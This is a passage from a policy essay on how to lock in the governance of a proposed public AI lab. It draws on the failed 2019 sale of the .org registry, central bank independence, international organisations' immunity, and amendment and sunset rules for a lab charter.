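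An asset lock keeps an organisation's property committed to its purpose. Britain applies one to community interest companies, a legal form for businesses with a social purpose. Such a company cannot give its assets away to its owners or turn itself into an ordinary company, but it can sell an asset at full market value if it keeps the money for its purpose. A lab with the same lock could therefore sell its model weights to a cloud company for €5 billion and spend the proceeds on research. To prevent this, the charter would need a separate ban on transferring the weights.

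A national statute is secure only while a majority of legislators supports it. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to approve an early election. On 28 October 2019 the government failed to get that many votes. Three days later it had a new act that set an election date and had needed only a simple majority to pass.

Treaties are the slowest to change. Forethought lists amendment thresholds ranging from two-thirds of members at WHO to unanimity at ITER, and national ratification can take much longer than the vote. In 1965 WHO's assembly adopted an amendment allowing it to suspend members that practise racial discrimination. The amendment has never taken effect because too few states have ratified it. But a treaty offers little protection when the members want a change, as Intelsat's members did when they privatised it.

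The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* credits CERN's binding treaty with letting it grow from a modest research facility into the leading laboratory in its field. The founding states signed that treaty in July 1953, and it took effect almost 15 months later. If EFAI's governments signed one in January 2027 and ratified it at the same speed, it would take effect in about April 2028, a year after the start date that Telecompaper reports. So EFAI will probably begin under national or existing EU law, and its first charter will matter even if a treaty follows.

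### The sale of .org

In 2019 an attempt to sell the registry for .org, the internet domain that many charities use, tested several of these locks at once. Public Interest Registry, a non-profit in Pennsylvania, runs .org under a contract with ICANN. Its parent, the non-profit Internet Society, supports the development of the internet and won the right to run .org in 2002. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the registry had revenue of nearly $95 million in 2018 and gave more than $48 million to its parent.

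On 13 November 2019 the registry announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped lead the opposition. The registry would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt to help pay for its own purchase.

The Internet Society's trustees were prepared to give up control of .org to protect the society from financial trouble, and they voted unanimously for the sale. A $1 billion endowment paying out 4% a year would yield $40 million, somewhat less than the registry had contributed in 2018, but the society would no longer depend on one business. A trustee wrote in CircleID (2020) that the endowment could guarantee the society's "long-term economic independence", but denied that this alone had decided the vote.

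Opponents feared that Ethos would raise prices, or earn money by suspending websites that governments or companies disliked. By EFF's count, 871 organisations and 27,183 people signed its letter. *No real winners in dot org decision* (2020), by the Internet Governance Project, a group of academic policy analysts, points out that some opponents were traders who held thousands of .org names for resale and only wanted to keep their costs down.

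Ethos responded by offering to limit price rises to 10% a year for eight years. EFF calculated that prices could still more than double in that time. Ethos also proposed a Stewardship Council with a veto over changes to the registry's policies on censorship and user data. However, the council's members would need approval from the registry's board, which Ethos would control.

The registry needed ICANN's consent to change owners, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold it under their contract. ICANN at first denied, in December 2019, that it had any power to intervene in the sale, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But it began asking the registry for details that month, and in January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, asked ICANN for information about the sale.

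Becerra could intervene because ICANN is a Californian charity and his office checks that charities follow their founding documents. ICANN's articles commit it to promoting the public interest in the internet's "operational stability". Becerra (15 April 2020) argued in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* that the sale put this stability at risk, because Ethos had no track record and the registry would have to pay taxes and repay a large loan within five years. He wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits.

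ICANN had five days left to decide, but the day after the letter it agreed with the registry to extend the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April its board refused consent. The directors objected that the debt would benefit the seller and the investors, that they lacked details about some of those investors, and that the owners might capture the Stewardship Council. They also did not want ICANN to become responsible for enforcing Ethos's promises. The two sides ended their agreement, and the registry did not ask ICANN to reconsider, according to Public Interest Registry's *Continued Stability for .ORG*.

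### What stopped it

The registry's charter was a weak obstacle to the sale. Internet Society's *PIR Articles of Incorporation* forbids using the surplus from a sale for private gain, and forbids any amendment that weakens this rule. But the proceeds would have gone to another charity. The articles also make supporting the Internet Society one of the registry's purposes, and a billion-dollar endowment would arguably have served that purpose. No court decided whether the sale would have complied.

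The Internet Society, which was selling the registry, was also its only member and therefore responsible for guarding it. The bylaws, published as Internet Society's *Amended and Restated Articles of Incorporation of Public Interest Registry (PIR)*, let the Society remove every director and authorise changes to the articles.

ICANN stopped the sale by using its right of consent, which worked much like a golden share. It is less clear whether it would have done so without Becerra's letter. The board wrote that the letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome", and it had many concerns of its own. But ICANN had earlier played down its authority, and it refused consent only 15 days after receiving his warning. In *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*, the Internet Society's chief executive complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator and shown itself susceptible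 to political pressure (Sullivan, 2020).

The sale might have failed anyway, because a Pennsylvania court still had to approve the registry's conversion to a for-profit company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). On the available evidence, ICANN's veto was essential and Becerra's letter made ICANN more willing to use it. The charters helped mainly by giving an outside official something to enforce, as OpenAI's charter did when two attorneys general set conditions for its restructuring.

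A veto can block a sale without making the existing owner more accountable, and the refusal did not improve how .org was run. The Internet Governance Project objected that the refusal left the registry free to raise prices by any amount, under an owner that had already tried to sell it, whereas Ethos's promises would have limited price rises for eight years. In May 2026 the Internet Society (2026) was still appointing the registry's board.

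Relying on one outside enforcer also has a drawback. Becerra answered to Californian voters, although people all over the world use .org. An attorney general could have used the same powers to press ICANN to favour Californian companies. If EFAI became a German foundation, the authorities of one German state would supervise it, which would give the host country another means of influence.

A lab could reduce this risk by letting several parties sue, such as any member state or any two members of the safety board. EU environmental law offers a model for including citizens. A group of 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each, can ask an EU institution to review an environmental decision. If the institution refuses, they can go to the EU's courts.

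### When a lab serves its own staff

Locking a lab's rules can also protect managers who run it for their own benefit. If the lab has secure funding, no voting investors and a charter that is almost impossible to amend, its managers can capture it themselves by raising their own salaries or spending its computing time on projects that interest nobody else.

Political scientists treat this as a problem of delegation. States give an organisation a task because its staff have more time and expertise than the states' own diplomats, but that expertise also makes it hard for the states to tell whether the staff are doing the task well. When there are many member states, each also has less reason to pay for close supervision, because the others share the benefit.

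Staff can use this freedom to enlarge their organisation. The economist Roland Vaubel found signs that the IMF lent more before reviews of its resources, which made it look more in need of money. An AI lab's managers could similarly start a large training run shortly before budget talks, so that the members would have to pay more or waste what they had already spent.

An organisation that earns its own income can be even harder to supervise. UNOPS, a United Nations agency that manages building projects, is funded by fees from its clients and had built up large reserves. Its managers committed about $60 million of them to companies connected to a single businessman, and much of that money was lost. The agency's head resigned in 2022. Sales revenue would protect an AI lab from a funder's threat to leave, but it would remove one of the funders' main reasons to examine the accounts.

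The broader evidence is more favourable to independence. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared 53 international organisations and found that those with more freedom from governments in practice performed better, while formal independence did not predict performance. Lall concluded that interference by states was a greater danger than self-serving staff. Delegates in the survey that Forethought cites also rated organisations with autonomous staff as better at solving problems.

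Still, most of these organisations handle aid, standards or advice, and their staff do not control anything as valuable as an unreleased AI model. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest making self-appointing boards at private AI labs easier to correct by having regulators appoint one or a few directors. This would give the government information and some influence without control. A public lab could give similar seats to people nominated by its member states' national audit offices, who would have little reason to protect either the managers or the ministries.

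Immunity from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because the legal protection that keeps a host state's courts out of the lab also prevents people the lab has harmed from suing. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died in the epidemic. American courts dismissed a lawsuit by victims because the UN was immune. The UN did not publicly acknowledge a role until 2016.

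A charter can keep immunity for the lab's premises and model weights but waive it for harm to outsiders. If the lab's medical model gave dangerous advice to 10,000 patients, they could sue for damages, but a court could not seize the model to pay them. Employees need a separate way to bring claims. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a claim by two workers, partly because they could have used the agency's own appeals board. A lab could likewise send staff disputes to an independent tribunal, which would also protect an engineer who reported that managers had hidden a failed test.

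### The example of central banks

Central banks are the usual example of how independent institutions can still be accountable. Governments let them set interest rates because politicians may want low rates before an election and leave the resulting inflation to their successors. Central banks have a narrow task and several checks on the people who perform it.

The European Central Bank's main task is to keep prices stable, which it defines as 2% inflation over the medium term. Its executive board members cannot serve a second term, so they have no reason to please governments to get reappointed. The bank publishes an account of each interest-rate meeting, and its president regularly answers questions from the European Parliament. In Britain, when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must explain why in an open letter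 to the finance minister.

Legal independence does not always produce independence in practice. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a comparison of central bank laws in 72 countries. In rich countries, banks with more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made little difference, and the turnover of governors predicted inflation better. In Argentina, governors lasted about a year on average in the 1980s.

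More recent research supports this. The economist Carola Binder collected reports of political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 onward and found that legal independence did not strongly predict which banks faced it. Turkey's president removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large rise in interest rates. Annual inflation passed 85% in 2022. The war in Ukraine and high energy prices also contributed, but few countries had inflation nearly that high.

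The economist Adam Posen offered another explanation for the link between central bank independence and low inflation in rich countries. He argued that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they defend the central bank, and that their influence is part of the reason inflation is low. A lab might also need people who would protest if its managers or members broke the rules. The .org registry had thousands of these people because charities used it every day. A research lab such as EFAI, with few users, would find it harder to build this support.

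### How narrow a lab's mandate can be

Outsiders can use inflation figures to judge a central bank without understanding everything it does, but an AI lab has no equivalent measure. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* gives the lab the goal of "building AI systems people can trust". If the lab released a model that gave excellent medical advice but leaked patients' data twice, some people would call this a success and others a failure. The managers could choose whichever measure of trust made them look best.

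In his 2018 book *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed stricter conditions for giving power to unelected officials. He argued that legislators should delegate a task only if they can set a clear goal and monitor progress, and that they should themselves make the major choices about who wins and loses. Some of a lab's tasks come much closer to meeting these conditions than others.

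| Task | Can outsiders check the result? | Does it involve major choices about winners and losers? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each safety evaluation within 30 days | Yes | No |
| Block models above a risk limit set by the member states | Mostly, if the tests are public | Sometimes |
| Match the best private models | Only roughly, since staff can train for the benchmarks | Sometimes |
| Divide computing time among members | Yes | Yes |

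A central bank's degree of independence therefore suits a safety board better than a whole lab. The member states could set the risk limit and leave the board to apply it. They should keep control over how computing time is allocated and what research the lab pursues, because those decisions favour some countries and industries over others. The board's mandate would still be less precise than an inflation target, since experts may disagree about whether a test measures the risk at all.

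The board's incentives may also make it too cautious. A central bank can miss its target in either direction, and the public sees both mistakes. If a safety board approves a dangerous model, everyone may see the accident, but few people notice what they lost when it blocks a safe one. The board could publish a yearly list of the models it blocked and compare them with similar models that other developers released. If hospitals had used ten of the released models for two years without serious harm, the board would have to explain why it had refused the lab's versions.

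### Rules written in 2026 for AI in 2030

Strong locks are risky when the technology changes quickly. Suppose a charter requires a full safety review for any model that takes more than 10^25 calculations to train. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^25 calculations in 2026 would need only about 1.2 × 10^23 in 2030. Developers could then build a model with the same dangerous abilities without triggering the review. If the threshold were part of a treaty, seven parliaments might have to approve a correction. The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25 but lets the Commission adjust it without a new law.

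A sunset clause solves this problem by ending a rule on a fixed date unless the members renew it. But it lets opponents defeat a safeguard by waiting. In 1994, the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If renewing a lab's safety veto took five of seven states, three states could end it by refusing. Sunset clauses are therefore better for special powers, such as founders' extra votes or a director's authority in an emergency, than for protections against those powers.

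Scheduled reviews keep the old rule in force until members agree on a better one, so a safeguard can't lapse by accident, but they may lead to no change. The IMF must review its members' quotas at least every five years, and the review that ended in 2020 left them unchanged. A lab could make its reviews harder to ignore by asking outside experts to draft specific amendments and requiring the council to vote on each one within 90 days.

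Graduated entrenchment gives different rules different levels of protection. The World Bank's main lending arm needs 75% of votes to increase its capital and 85% for most changes to its charter, according to Forethought, while any change to the right to withdraw requires every member's agreement. At CERN, the Council can amend the financial rules attached to the convention with a two-thirds majority, but all member states must accept changes to the convention itself. A seven-state AI lab could use a similar structure:

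| Type of rule | Who can change it | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and computing thresholds | Safety board, with published reasons | 30 days |
| Committee seats and budget procedures | Five of seven states | Six months |
| Ban on investor votes, safety veto, transfer of model weights | Six of seven states in two votes a year apart | More than a year |

The rule for amending the charter needs the strongest protection too. Otherwise five states could lower the threshold for changing the ban on investor votes, then remove the ban under the new threshold. The safety board should be able to tighten a test immediately but should have to wait before relaxing one, because an unnecessary delay is easier to undo than the release of a dangerous model's weights.

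Sweden uses a similar delay for its fundamental laws, which parliament can usually amend only by voting twice, with an election in between. Requiring two votes a year apart to change a lab's charter would also give an investor offering urgent funding less leverage to demand voting shares. A lab with nine months of cash could not change its charter in time, so the investor would have to accept other terms or let the lab fail. Anthropic's trust has less protection of this kind, because others can amend its powers.

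The same delay could destroy the lab if the investor refused to compromise, so the member states would need to guarantee enough money to keep it running for at least a year, including the time between the two votes.
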